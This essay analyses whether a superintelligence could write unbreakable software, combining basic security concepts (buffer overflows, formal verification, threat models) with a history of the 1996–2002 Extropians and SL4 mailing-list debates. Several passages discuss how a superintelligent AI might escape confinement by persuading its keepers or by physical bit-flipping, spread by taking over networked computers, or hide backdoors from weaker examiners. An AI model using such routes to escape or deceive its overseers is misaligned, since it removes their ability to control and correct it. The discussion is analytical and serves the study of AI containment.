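# Could a superintelligence write software with no exploitable flaws? The early-2000s debate and the evidence since

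## What would it mean for software to have no exploitable flaws?

Software security is the work of keeping programs within the limits their owners have set, even when someone is trying to push them past those limits. Shirey (2007) says in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for the engineers who write internet standards, that most systems have at least one weakness of the kind attackers look for. From 1996 to 2002, members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued about whether software has such weaknesses because human programmers aren't clever enough or because every complex system has holes. They asked whether a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could write software that no attacker could subvert.

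"Subvert" can mean several quite different things, and the answer changes with the meaning.

### Flaws, policies and threat models

A bug is a defect that makes a program behave differently from what its author intended, so a program can be flawed only relative to an intended design. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* treats every program as an attempt to use a general-purpose computer to imitate the ideal machine its designer had in mind. Something has gone wrong when the real computer reaches a state that neither matches a state of the ideal machine nor is a normal step between two such states.

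An *exploitable flaw*, which security engineers usually call a vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its security policy forbids. Most bugs, such as a misspelt menu, have no bearing on security. An *exploit* is the input or procedure that uses the flaw. Dullien describes exploits as programs because, once a flaw has put the computer into a state nobody planned for, each further input works as an instruction to a machine that nobody meant to build.

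Whether software has an exploitable flaw depends on its *security policy*, which states what the system must never allow, and to whom. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* lists three common subjects for a policy: which operations each user may perform (access control), what people may infer from watching the system (information flow), and whether one user can prevent others from using it (availability). People have to choose the policy because they can't infer it from the code. For example, showing every message to every visitor would be a serious flaw in an email service but is the purpose of a public notice board.

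The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen official definitions. Several mention violations of a security policy, but one is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". No physical system is free of vulnerabilities by that definition, so there would be no point in asking whether a superintelligence could write software without them. The question is still debatable under the policy-based definitions.

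A policy needs a *threat model*, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, touch and compute. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) tells people who write internet standards to use a threat model to identify the attacks they are worried about and to explicitly rule others out of scope. Its model for the internet assumes an attacker who can read, delete and forge nearly anything that travels over the network, but who hasn't taken over the computers at either end. It adds that nearly every security system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

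### A message that is too long

Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's message. A byte holds roughly one character. The seventeenth byte, just after the buffer, records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. A routine copies each incoming message into the buffer, byte by byte, until the message ends. The programmer assumed that nobody would send more than 16 bytes, so the routine doesn't check the length.

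A 10-byte message fits in the buffer, but a 17-byte message overflows it, and the last byte overwrites the administrator record. If the sender has set that byte to 1, the program treats a stranger as an administrator, which the policy forbids. The missing check is therefore an exploitable flaw, and the 17-byte message is the exploit. In real programs, the neighbouring memory may hold something more valuable, such as the location of the next instruction to run, and an attacker who overwrites that can sometimes take over the whole program.

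A one-line check can fix this by comparing the message's length with 16 before copying and returning an error if the length is greater. But programmers can make simple mistakes in such checks. They may write 17 instead of 16, or store the length as a number that can be negative. A length of −1 then passes the check because it is not greater than 16, but the copying step treats the same bits as an enormous positive number. Dullien mentions a copy of "negative" length in Apache, a widely used web server, that much of the security community thought was harmless until someone exploited it.

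Testing can't settle the matter. There are 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different messages of exactly 16 bytes, before anyone has tried a longer one. A proof can settle it, because a proof deals with all messages at once. It needs a *specification* first, a precise statement of what the program must do, against which someone can check it. For the copying routine that could be as follows. For every message *m* of length *n*, and every state of memory beforehand:

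- if *n* ≤ 16, the first *n* bytes of the buffer afterwards equal *m*;
- if *n* > 16, the routine returns an error and leaves the buffer as it was;
- in both cases, every byte outside the buffer and the routine's own working space stays the same.

The argument for the third condition is short. The routine writes only to position *i* of the buffer, where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1. It reaches the copying step only if *n* ≤ 16. So *i* never exceeds 15, and position 15 is the last byte of the buffer. No message, whatever its length or content, changes the administrator record. (A full proof also has to show that *n* can't be negative, and a programmer who had made the Apache sort of mistake would get stuck right there.)

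*Formal verification* is this kind of reasoning done in full. Someone proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, usually with a *proof checker*, a program that confirms that each step of the proof is valid. The result holds only if the *trusted computing base* works correctly. This base is everything the security claim depends on, including whatever the proof takes for granted. For the copying routine, it includes the processor that compares *n* with 16 and the proof checker itself. It also includes the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, unless someone has verified that translation too. The operating-system kernel seL4 (a kernel is the innermost layer, on which all other programs run) has a machine-checked proof, and its developers publish a list of what they assume, which includes the hardware, the code that starts the machine and some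 low-level assembly code.

### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who calls a program secure may be making any of four claims.

The weakest, the *class claim*, is that the program has no flaws of one known kind. Programmers can often achieve this without proving anything themselves, by writing in a memory-safe language, where built-in checks stop a write past the end of a buffer. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, an alert that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with the FBI in February 2025, calls overflows "unforgivable defects", partly because manufacturers have well-documented ways to prevent them and many still don't. The class claim is useful but narrow. The agencies warn that developers can switch the protection off, and that a safe language in one part of a product does nothing for unsafe code in the libraries around it. A program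 with no overflows can also have other kinds of flaw, such as one that emails a user's password to a stranger.

The *conformity claim* is that the program meets its written specification. This usually rules out much more than a claim that specific kinds of flaw are absent, since a full specification also excludes kinds that nobody thought to list. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* describes the absence of common programming errors as merely a useful by-product of the proof.

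A specification can leave something out. The three conditions above require the first *n* bytes of the buffer to equal the message, but they don't restrict the other 16 − *n*. Suppose one user sends a 16-byte message and the next user sends "hello". The buffer now holds "hello" followed by the last eleven bytes of the first user's message. If another part of the program sends the whole buffer back as a confirmation, the second user can read those eleven bytes, even though the routine met every condition and nothing overflowed.

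Schneider's analysis explains this difficulty with secrecy. With access control, an inspector can look at a single run of a program and point to the forbidden step. Checking information flow requires comparing many possible runs, because whether those eleven bytes reveal anything depends on whether they would have been different had the first user written something else. If a specification permits any contents in the leftover bytes, which seems harmless, a program can satisfy it by always leaving the last user's text there. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warned early on that secrecy might not follow easily from a proof of correctness, and later proved confidentiality as a separate property.

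The *input claim* is that no attacker who acts only through a program's inputs can make the program violate its policy. The attacker may send any inputs, in any order, and study the replies. Dullien works out an exact version for a toy server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password. The server's policy is that nobody should be able to get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Formally, a defender stores a secret under a random password, and for every strategy an attacker could choose, the probability of having extracted the secret after *k* inputs must be at most *k*/2³², which is what blind guessing would give. Because this limit covers every strategy, it applies to attackers of any intelligence.

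Dullien then strengthens the attacker, who may now stop the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory, apart from a few protected cells. He compares two versions of the server, both built to imitate the same ideal machine. One stores its records in a plain array, and the other uses linked lists for speed. A single flipped bit is enough to extract the secret from the linked-list version. Dullien proves that against the array version, the flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra inputs would, when there are some four billion possible passwords. The proof is by hand, assumes the array version is secure when nobody tampers with memory, and leaves two lemmas for the reader to check against the code. So the same code can be safe under one threat model and exploitable under another, and complexity that doesn't affect ordinary users can greatly help an attacker.

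The last claim, the *total claim*, is that no attacker can make the system violate its policy, even by tampering with the chips or by phoning the operator and pretending to be the boss. It also rules out attacks through side channels, which are leaks through timing, power consumption or other physical effects outside the program's intended outputs. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that even the seL4 confidentiality proof excludes timing channels. The total claim concerns the whole arrangement of machines, buildings and staff much more than the software, and a proof about code can't establish that the staff are honest.

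A program can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a program that discards every input and never replies will keep every secret but fail any useful specification, so the question has to be about *useful* software. Still, the order is right for most practical purposes, and each claim usually takes much more work to establish than the one before.

Much of the disagreement over unbreakable software comes from people defending one of these claims while their opponents attack another. Some people correctly point out that the corrected copying routine can't overflow, then wrongly conclude that a clever enough author could secure all the world's computers. Others reply that all code has holes because an attacker can always bribe a technician, which is true of attackers but doesn't show that the code is flawed. The seL4 developers ask whether their own kernel has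 zero bugs and answer ["Yes, of course, and no, of course not,"](#) which is a fair reply as long as nobody has specified which claim is meant.

### How capable is the attacker?

Whether a flaw counts as exploitable also depends on the attacker, and this matters more here than in ordinary security work. Engineers often measure protection by its *work factor*, which Shirey defines as the estimated effort or time that an intruder with specified expertise and resources would need to defeat it. By that measure, a flaw may be tolerable if it is hard enough to exploit. A superintelligence might protect its software well against human attackers even if it left some flaws in the code, because no human would find them. Their obscurity would offer much less protection against an attacker as capable as the author.

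Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the mailing-list debate, predicted that a superintelligence would go through the computer security of the future "without even trying". He expected the software of that time to contain "huge masses of slightly flawed code". His prediction is about a vastly superior attacker facing flawed code. Even if it is correct, it does not settle what would happen if a superintelligence wrote the software, or if one wrote it and another attacked it.

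How much the attacker's ability matters depends on the claim. It doesn't matter for the corrected copying routine, because no message overflows the buffer. It matters somewhat for passwords, since their strength depends on a limit to the number of guesses. For the total claim, where the attacker can talk to the operator, ability might matter more than anything else.

The question is whether a superintelligence, given a useful specification, a security policy and a threat model, could write a program that no attacker within that threat model can cause to violate the policy. A further question is whether the answer stays the same when the attacker is as capable as the author, and when the threat model includes every physical attack and every way of manipulating people.

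## What did the mailing-list debate of 1996 to 2002 say?

Extropians was a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope technology will extend human abilities far beyond their present limits. SL4, named after a scale of "future shock", was a later and narrower list, mostly about superintelligence. Flawless software came up on these lists because other questions depended on it, such as whether an AI could take over the internet or whether anyone could keep one locked up. Neither list held a formal debate on the subject, so the arguments are scattered across six years of email. Yudkowsky treated security as hopeless in some posts and relied on it in others.

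### Can a clever enough intruder get into anything?

In October 1996 Dan Clemmensen suggested on the Extropians list that a program might seize the internet's computers and use their processing power to make itself more intelligent. The thread was about "perversion attacks", the novelist Vernor Vinge's phrase for sneaking into vital systems and using them against somebody. On 28 October, in *Re: Perversion attacks*, Anders Sandberg (1996) granted that computer security was full of holes. But he thought breaking in would take time and effort even for a superintelligence, and he called it a myth that a smart enough being could crack everything.

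Clemmensen (1996) replied the next day that this depended on how smart the being became. He described a program that starts with computers that have almost no defences, uses them to improve itself, moves on to slightly better defended ones, and repeats. He expected plenty of easy targets at the start, because many administrators reckon that preventing a break-in would cost them more than suffering one, and because many people build their passwords from a spouse's initials and digits of their phone number. He exempted only computers that were off the network or whose administrators "really care".

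These two positions are compatible. Sandberg denied that intelligence is enough to break into every system, while Clemmensen needed it to be enough only for most of them. By exempting careful administrators, Clemmensen conceded a good part of Sandberg's point. His evidence was about neglect, so it shows that a superintelligence would find many badly maintained computers. It is little help in judging whether a superintelligence could break into a computer that someone very capable had tried hard to protect.

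On 1 November, Sandberg added that clever intrusions usually rely on things outside the computer, such as physical break-ins, discarded paperwork, or phone calls that trick users into giving information away. Yudkowsky (1996) disagreed three days later, drawing on his own experience of breaking into a MOO, a text-based online world where users can build rooms and objects and attach small programs, called methods, to them.

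One MOO, LambdaMOO, had a role-playing game with magic. When a player cast a spell, the game ran a method called magic_effect on the player's room, which could change the amount of magic present. The game didn't check who owned the method, so any player could attach their own magic_effect to the room and cast extremely powerful spells. Yudkowsky chose this example because it was a surface error that the game's managers had already fixed, so he was free to discuss it. He said the serious break-ins came from finding many small conceptual flaws and linking them into a "fatal chain". These attacks took a year or so of practice, but didn't require a stolen password, a forged network packet or a superintelligence.

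This was a better argument than Clemmensen's, because it concerned flaws in the code itself. The magic_effect bug breaks the input claim, because a player using only the game's own features could make it do something its rules forbade. The missing ownership check also resembles the missing length check in the copying routine. Still, a MOO is unusually easy to attack, since every user can write programs that run inside it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that future computers would probably be more secure. His forecast that a superintelligence would compromise them anyway depended on their code still being flawed.

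He mentioned in passing that he had also tried to create "uncrackable systems" in the MOO. He didn't say whether any of them held.

In 1998 Brian Atkins, who later helped to run the Singularity Institute (a nonprofit that Yudkowsky worked for, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked the Extropians list about locking up a superintelligent AI. Many members seemed to think it would escape whatever anyone did, and Atkins found that far-fetched. Yudkowsky replied with four difficulties:

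- **Imperfect programs.** Even the best programs aren't absolutely secure. Sun, the maker of the Java programming language, had announced a security flaw in it, although Yudkowsky regarded Java as a language designed for nothing but security.
- **Persuasion.** A superintelligence that fully understood how people persuade one another could probably manipulate its keepers, and it would need only one of them to make an opening.
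- **Physical manipulation.** Attackers had already worked out how to extract secrets from hardened chips by using radiation to flip bits and then studying the faulty arithmetic. A superintelligence might find physical tricks of this kind that work even against perfectly designed software.
- **Cost.** Java ran about ten times slower than C++, a language with fewer built-in checks. Yudkowsky guessed that a prison good enough for a superintelligence, with several such layers, would slow it by a factor of a thousand, and that less scrupulous groups would then have an AI ten years earlier. (A thousand is about ten doublings, so the estimate fits computers that double in speed every year.)

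Only the point about Java concerns flaws in code. The points about persuasion and radiation are objections to the total claim, and they would stand even if the code were perfect. The point about speed is an objection to usefulness, and it has dated worst because it depends on how much slower safe languages were in 1998. But anyone relying on the prison needed all four objections to fail, and Yudkowsky suggested the chance of that was perhaps 5%.

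### Is designed software always fragile?

The earlier arguments were about software written by humans. Also in 1998, Yudkowsky and Eugen Leitl argued about software that superintelligences might write for themselves. Yudkowsky set out their disagreement as two lists of assumptions. By his account, Leitl believed that anything an intelligent designer makes is fragile, however intelligent the designer, because the failure or exploitation of one part brings down the whole. He said Leitl also believed that evolution was nearly always a better way to make something robust.

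Yudkowsky thought the fragility came from human designers. People think slowly and can attend to only one thing at a time, so they build long chains of parts that fail if any one part fails. They can rotate a shape in their heads because they have a large visual cortex, but they have no "codic cortex" for code and must reason through a program a piece at a time. He thought a mind with a codic cortex would perceive a program's behaviour directly, as people perceive shapes.

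Genetic programming, which breeds programs or circuits by random variation and selection, had produced a good example for Leitl's side, a circuit that recognised words using about a hundred cells of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit was a tangle of feedback loops that exploited undocumented electrical effects in the silicon, and no human engineer would have designed it. Yudkowsky agreed that it showed the shortcomings of human design. He likened human designs to Lego, and evolved ones to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters that is far stronger in every section but upside down.

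The example also shows why it is hard to evolve secure systems. Selection keeps designs that pass the tests, but they may still fail on inputs nobody tested, which are the ones an attacker looks for. It is also very hard to prove anything about a circuit that depends on undocumented effects, because a proof has to start from a description of what the parts do.

Yudkowsky's optimism also had a large gap, because it assumed that superintelligences wouldn't attack one another on purpose. He expected their goals to converge, so he planned only for hostile code that arises by accident, from copying errors in an enormous computer. He argued that the complexity of such accidents grows with the logarithm of the computing power available. Multiplying the power by a thousand would then add only a fixed amount to the complexity of the worst accident, and the defences would still need few resources.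 He said explicitly that this held "in the absence of deliberate attack", so it offers no reassurance to anyone who doubts that all superintelligences would want the same things.

They also discussed whether a greater mind could hide a flaw from a lesser one. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a vastly intelligent being plants secret functions in a device that whole civilisations use, and lesser superintelligences fail to notice them. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind with 10⁷⁰ operations per second could not hide something in a design of 10⁹ bytes from a mind with 10⁴⁰. He argued that any part the weaker mind couldn't understand would raise an alarm, so the stronger mind would have to make the design look completely transparent when it wasn't. He admitted there was "absolutely no way" he could prove this.

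Those numbers give the examiner 10³¹ operations per second for every byte of the design, but the number of possible inputs grows much faster than their length in bytes. At one operation per input, the examiner could try every 16-byte message in about a thirtieth of a second, but trying every 32-byte message would take about 10³⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Speed alone therefore isn't enough, and the examiner would have to understand the design well enough to reason about all inputs at once. Yudkowsky was guessing about whether a design can resist that kind of understanding while appearing not to.

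### The Sysop

By March 2000 Yudkowsky needed secure software for a plan of his own. He was arguing on the Extropians list with den Otter, who wanted to survive the arrival of superintelligence by uploading, which means copying one's mind into a computer and then improving it. Yudkowsky objected in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) that den Otter wouldn't be the only one to upload. If a thousand people did so and became enormously powerful, they could all live safely side by side if the laws of physics favoured defence, but Yudkowsky thought history made this extraordinarily unlikely. If attack had the advantage, they would fight until one of them owned the solar system.

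He concluded that they would need a peace treaty that didn't depend on trusting a human judge. He proposed a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a superintelligence that would stop the thousand from harming one another and divide resources equally between them. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in the same thread the next day that each of a thousand rivals has a 0.1% chance of winning a fight, while a trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which is still 300 times better. When another member asked to be the treaty himself, Yudkowsky refused, saying that he couldn't see the man's source code and almost certainly wouldn't trust it if he could.

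Both the name and the design come from computing. On an ordinary computer, a program can't write to the disk or the network directly. It has to send a request to the operating system, using a fixed set of permitted requests called an API (application programming interface), and the operating system can deny it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's book-length plan for a benevolent AI, published in June 2001, describes one future that people might imagine, in which a superintelligence acts as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. Inhabitants could do what they liked with their share of the matter, but an attempt to hurt someone against their will would fail the way a forbidden disk write fails.

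This is why the scheme needs software that its inhabitants can't subvert. When an intruder takes over an ordinary operating system, the owner can unplug the machine and reinstall everything from a clean copy. Nobody would be outside the Sysop to do that. An inhabitant who found one sufficiently serious exploitable flaw could control the matter that everybody else lives in or consists of. The inhabitants would be formidable attackers, since many would be uploaded minds with centuries to spend on the problem. Den Otter feared that a Sysop would find it simplest to kill its subjects. In his reply, Yudkowsky assumed that there was no significant probability of anyone "breaking loose", by which he meant successfully doing something dangerous outside the API.

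He had expected a superintelligence to get through every human defence, yet he expected the Sysop to hold. He gave den Otter a one-sentence reason: "Offense may win over defense in physical reality, but not in software." He didn't argue for it there, but one can see a case for it. A wall has to withstand whatever force an attacker can bring, whereas a program can do only what its instructions allow, and its author can leave out the dangerous operation. The corrected copying routine is safe for this reason.

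Software runs on physical machines, though, and Yudkowsky's own 1998 list included attacks that flip bits with radiation. The sentence to den Otter is true of the Sysop only if the inhabitants can reach the hardware only through the software. The idea included this condition, since the Sysop controls all the matter, but the system's security then depends on that physical monopoly as well as on good code.

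Yudkowsky therefore seems to have moved to a different question between 1996 and 2000 rather than changed his mind. In 1996 he was asking what human-written software a superintelligence could break, and by 2000 he was asking what software it could build. He could consistently believe that a superintelligence will always be able to break human software and that no one will ever be able to break a superintelligence's software, provided that flaws come from the programmer and not from the nature of software, as he had told Leitl.

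Yudkowsky also didn't claim that the Sysop would be flawless. When den Otter asked who would monitor it, Yudkowsky said he had considered a "programmer override" but thought the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of not having one. An override would also have been the most valuable target in the system, though he didn't give that as a reason. He wrote that they would have to get it right the first time, "meaning not flawlessness but flaw tolerance". A flaw-tolerant system can contain mistakes without any one of them being fatal. When den Otter pointed out that a simple glitch might change the Sysop's goals, Yudkowsky accepted responsibility for estimating the chance of that without bias, but he gave no estimate.

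*Creating Friendly AI* describes perfect software as "easy for a programmer to improve and impossible for a programmer to break". Yudkowsky presents this as an exercise in imagining perfection before making any compromises, and the same passage gives perfect software a telepathic user interface and a length of twenty lines. The description is not evidence that he thought such software possible, although it could pass for a forecast when quoted alone.

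Jim Fehlinger worried that the Sysop would have to go on protecting its subjects forever, however they changed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied on 15 March that the scenario was his prediction of what a benevolent superintelligence would choose, and that such a mind would abandon the arrangement if it failed or proved unnecessary. By August the Singularity Institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website, according to Atkins (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, and preferred to talk about a "Transition Guide", a benevolent AI that might or might not become a Sysop.

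Atkins, defending the idea against Sandberg, described the Sysop as a layer of basic services, like electricity or the US Constitution, that would rule out a slide towards extinction without limiting what people built on top. Sandberg doubted that such a layer was possible, partly because some threats might be undecidable and partly because the Sysop would have to keep growing to stay ahead of its subjects. He preferred a future with no central protector, in which countermeasures emerge as disasters happen. Atkins called that gambling. By then both were comparing risks. Sandberg's objection that a protector "hides all the enormous complexity inside the system" is fair against any plan whose hardest part is a program that nobody knows how to write.

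### How safe would a Sysop have to be?

The argument resumed on SL4 in December 2001, between Atkins and Jeff Bone. Atkins had written that a Sysop "is not about providing perfect safety". He said that preventing 99.999% of bad things would be a worthy goal, and that even preventing 10% would be worth doing. Bone (2001) replied on 7 December, in *Re: Sysop yet again*, that building an agent to *eliminate* involuntary risk was quixotic and perhaps irrational. He did not object to minimising that risk, as long as the agent's activities had limits.

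Bone argued from actuarial tables. He recalled an analysis in which people no longer died of disease, old age or violence, but accidents still limited their average lifespan to about 600 years. He thought nearly everyone would be dead by 1,200. That overstated it a little, since with a constant yearly risk of 1 in 600, about one person in seven would still be alive. Over an unlimited future, any constant risk above zero becomes a near certainty. He listed some dangers that a Sysop might not be able to stop, including a nearby supernova and a physics experiment that destabilises the vacuum. He admitted that most were probably fantasy, but argued that there must be whole classes of danger that nobody has thought of.

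By the same arithmetic, if a Sysop prevented 99.999% of fatal accidents, the figure Atkins gave, the average life would lengthen from 600 years to 60 million. The risk never reaches zero, as Bone said, but Atkins was right that this is a poor reason to reject the Sysop.

Their exchange has less bearing on software than it seems to, because a supernova, unlike an intelligent attacker, doesn't search for flaws. Cutting the rate of chance disasters by a factor of 100,000 is an enormous improvement. But if a Sysop blocks 99,999 of 100,000 methods of attack, a capable inhabitant will look for the remaining one and may be able to use it repeatedly. Nearly perfect protection might therefore be useless against the Sysop's own citizens.

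Bone also objected that "safe" is a value judgement, and that people trade safety against liberty, as the United States was doing in the months after 11 September. This is the problem of choosing a security policy, but for a whole civilisation. Better engineering wouldn't solve it, because a Sysop with no exploitable flaws could still be a disaster if it enforced the wrong policy.

### "Impossibility of computer security?"

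The fullest discussion began on Extropians on the evening of 16 September 2002. Wei Dai had written Crypto++, a widely used library of encryption code. He had just read about security holes in OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The holes let attackers run any code they liked on somebody else's machine. Dai (2002), in *impossibility of computer security?*, found it disturbing that software whose only purpose was security could make security worse. He asked what caused "this seeming inability of human beings to write secure software", and what it implied for the future. The replies came over the next two days under the subject line *Re: impossibility of computer security?*

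Harvey Newstrom (2002), a security consultant, answered the same night. One of his two reasons was that "you can't prove a negative", since nobody can show that no one will ever think of a new technique.

This slogan is wrong as a statement about mathematics, since the argument about the 16-byte buffer proves a negative, namely that no message changes the administrator record. Newstrom's example was better. A server running SSL (the encryption system that OpenSSL implements) had good encryption, and its error message revealed nothing useful. But the server took some time to check the password for a real username and refused a nonexistent one almost at once, so an attacker could try a list of names, time the refusals, and learn which accounts were real. Newstrom said the leak was trivial to block once people knew about it, but nobody had thought to look at the timing before.

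This is a side channel. An engineer could have correctly proved that the reply contained the same words in both cases and still missed it. Nobody can prove the negative that nothing has been left off the list of things to check.

Newstrom's other reason was speed. New products and features appear every month, and each raises new security questions before anyone has settled the old ones. He thought it might be possible to write secure software, but not fast enough, or not as fast as other people write insecure software. He expected the struggle to go on forever and doubted that any magic technology, including "Singularity-Santa", would end it. Yet his second reason seems to leave that possibility open, because an author who could do a year's careful work in an afternoon might keep up.

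Dai (2002) agreed with both of Newstrom's points but replied that neither applied. He said he wouldn't have minded so much if the attacks had been innovative or subtle, but they were "just plain old buffer overflows", and a rush of new features hadn't caused them. He concluded that there had to be some more fundamental cause if people couldn't keep the simplest holes out of their security software.

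I think this is the sharpest observation in the thread, and the people who posted after it mostly didn't take it up.

On 17 September, Leitl (2002) told Dai not to be disturbed. He wrote that software is buggy, to a degree that depends on the programmers' skill, the language they use, the number of critical readers, and the age of the code. He therefore called security "a continuum", and said the projects Dai had named usually fixed a hole within a day or so of its announcement.

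That is a sensible way to choose between products, but it doesn't answer Dai, because a quick repair doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who found the hole first and kept quiet. And although whole systems can be more or less secure, some claims about them are either true or false, such as the claim that no message can overflow the buffer.

When asked what this implied for the future, Leitl said that computers should grow their own code, and added, "Isn't it obvious?" He didn't elaborate, but his answer fits the view Yudkowsky had attributed to him four years earlier, that evolved things are sturdier than designed ones.

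Robert Bradbury (2002) was more pessimistic. He thought it unlikely that any single system would ever be completely secure, and pointed to a recent note in which Sandberg had argued for "multi-ringed" security, with several defences one inside another. For example, if each of three rings stops nine attacks in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But if all three contain the same flawed library, an attack that exploits the flaw gets through all of them, and the figure may be closer to one in ten. Independence is hard to achieve because an intelligent attacker will look for shared flaws of this kind.

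Bradbury also suggested that the nearest thing to secure software in nature is an immune system. Immune systems sometimes fail, though natural selection presumably improves them, and he thought that might be the best anyone could hope for. The analogy leaves out that programmers, unlike evolution, can reason about every case in advance. About an hour later, Sandberg (2002) argued from Gödel and Turing that no fully general security checker could be both reliable and complete.

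Lee Daniel Crocker (2002) argued that if nobody is sure that security is possible, "we should make damned sure it's unnecessary". Businesses and governments assume that information will reach only the people they mean it for. He thought it would be safer to assume that "bits will always escape" and to arrange life so that people can thrive anyway.

Dai (2002) replied that evening that he worried most about uploading his mind or connecting his brain directly to a computer. He asked whether he would have to accept that everything in his mind would leak. Worse, someone on the other side of the world might gain "root access", the unlimited control that an administrator has over a machine, and start changing his goals and values. He wrote that until recently he had always assumed people could solve these problems, and he asked how anyone could thrive without being able to trust their computers.

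Crocker (2002) conceded on 18 September that control was a "stickier issue" than leaks, but he thought it was easier to solve because hardware can provide more of the protection. A machine can be built to reject changes to its settings unless someone is in a particular room or has a physical key, so a thief who has only learned a password can't change them. Schneider's distinction between access control and information flow partly supports this, since an unauthorised command is easier to detect than a leak.

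Crocker saw the limit of his own proposal. A mind's core values would be safest in read-only memory, which no message can alter. But he thought a rational being would let what others say affect even its core values, so it couldn't keep them there. Someone can corrupt a mind through the same channel it learns from, and no hardware lock can block bad arguments while letting good ones through.

In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai (2012) looked back on the OpenSSH and OpenSSL holes while replying to Nick Szabo, a fellow cryptography enthusiast. Szabo had argued that if protection against malicious software could become as strong as good encryption, it wouldn't matter how smart the software was. Dai had once thought along similar lines, and had started Crypto++ partly to protect people against something like the villain of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He had changed his mind for two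 reasons. Outside cryptography, the economics of security seemed to favour the attacker heavily. Also, an AI might talk someone out of their goals with a very convincing but wrong argument, and Dai saw no way to say whether that person had been "subverted" without talking about goals. He therefore concluded that solving security in full generality was essentially the same problem as making an AI benevolent.

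That conclusion applies to the total claim, which includes minds inside the system, but not to the copying routine, which has no goals to corrupt.

### The argument that nobody quite made

The *parity argument* seems to lie behind much of this. The argument is that human programmers write insecure software because their attackers are as intelligent as they are, so a far more intelligent author, facing no equals, could write software that nobody could break. This is a reconstruction. Nobody in these threads stated it, though several people came close to parts of it.

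In April 2002, for example, members of the Extropians list were discussing Kazaa, a popular file-sharing network that ran on millions of home computers. In *Re: SECURITY: Kaaza*, a member signing as Robert doubted that the network was "unhackable" unless its makers were much smarter than Microsoft. Robert linked security to the developers' intelligence, but compared them only with other developers, not with attackers.

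The following month a worm appeared on Kazaa, and Bradbury asked what would have happened if it had been an amoral "seed AI", meaning an AI that can improve its own code. Samantha Atkins (2002), in *Re: SECURITY: Kazaa hacked by worm*, thought a simple worm was a very long way from an AI that eats the internet. Bradbury (2002) then read the details and calmed down somewhat. The worm was a folder of infected files that users had to run themselves, and Kazaa's own security code seemed to have held.

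Yudkowsky joined in on 21 May, writing that no human programmer could defend a network against a seed AI because "Humans do not write *flawless code*." Sandberg (2002) quoted him and replied that AIs were unlikely to write it either, "unless they are very smart AIs and it is very simple code". He had been reading about termites, which resist disease better in groups than alone, and suggested using many moderately smart programs to guard the network. He argued that protecting a computer is a much narrower task than being a seed AI, so a given amount of AI technology should achieve more in defence. The guards would only have to make it very unlikely that an intruder got past all of them.

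Sandberg's "unless" is the closest anyone came to agreement. He allowed that a sufficiently intelligent author might write flawless code if the code was simple. The parity argument has no such condition. It also differs from what Yudkowsky had told Leitl in 1998, when he blamed human fragility on narrow attention and slow thought. Those limits would produce flaws even if every attacker were incompetent, so a better author would write better code whoever was attacking. The parity argument instead makes security depend on the author's lead over the attacker, so a superintelligence facing another superintelligence would be in the same position as human programmers are now.

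Dai's evidence does not fit well with the parity view. According to Dai, attackers exploited OpenSSH and OpenSSL through a kind of mistake that everyone in the field already knew about. Attackers who matched the developers in intelligence might be expected to succeed through more ingenious attacks, like the timing leak that Newstrom described.

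## Why do programmers lose to hackers who are no smarter than they are?

Written out as steps, the parity argument goes like this:

1. A useful program contains many exploitable flaws when its authors first write it.
2. The defender has to find and remove all of them, whereas an attacker needs only one.
3. Defender and attacker search with about equal skill, and neither finds everything.
4. So the attacker will probably find a flaw that the defender missed.
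5. A far smarter defender would find every flaw that a weaker attacker could find, which would leave the attacker with nothing.

In February 2002, Bradbury urged the Extropians list to choose open-source software because he feared that a runaway AI would exploit closed-source programs. Yudkowsky told him not to bother for that reason. He called open-source security "hot stuff when you're competing with other humans", but wasn't sure it would make much difference to an AI. His argument resembles step 5, except that the attacker is the smarter one.

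### The arithmetic of missing one

Suppose a program starts with *n* exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability *p*. Then the attacker searches, and would find any given flaw with probability *q*. A flaw leads to a breach only if the defender misses it and the attacker finds it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

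1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)ⁿ.

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Defender's chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Attacker's chance of finding each flaw (*q*) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | about 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | about 8.6% |

In the first row, the defender is nine times as likely as the attacker to find any given flaw, but still loses more than half the time. Reducing the share of flaws the defender misses by a factor of 100 cuts the risk to 1%, but a better attacker raises it again. If *p* is below 1, the risk is zero for every *q* only when *n* is zero. (If *p* = 1, the risk is also zero, because the defender leaves no flaws behind.) Someone who doesn't know how capable the attacker will be therefore can't settle for a small number of flaws.

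The formula also shows that equality matters less than step 3 implies, and that the more important part of step 3 is "neither finds everything". If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, a breach is practically certain. If both are 0.99, the chance is 63%, and if both are 0.9999, it is 1%. The chance varies this much between equally matched searchers because the defender goes first, and a good enough defender leaves almost nothing to find.

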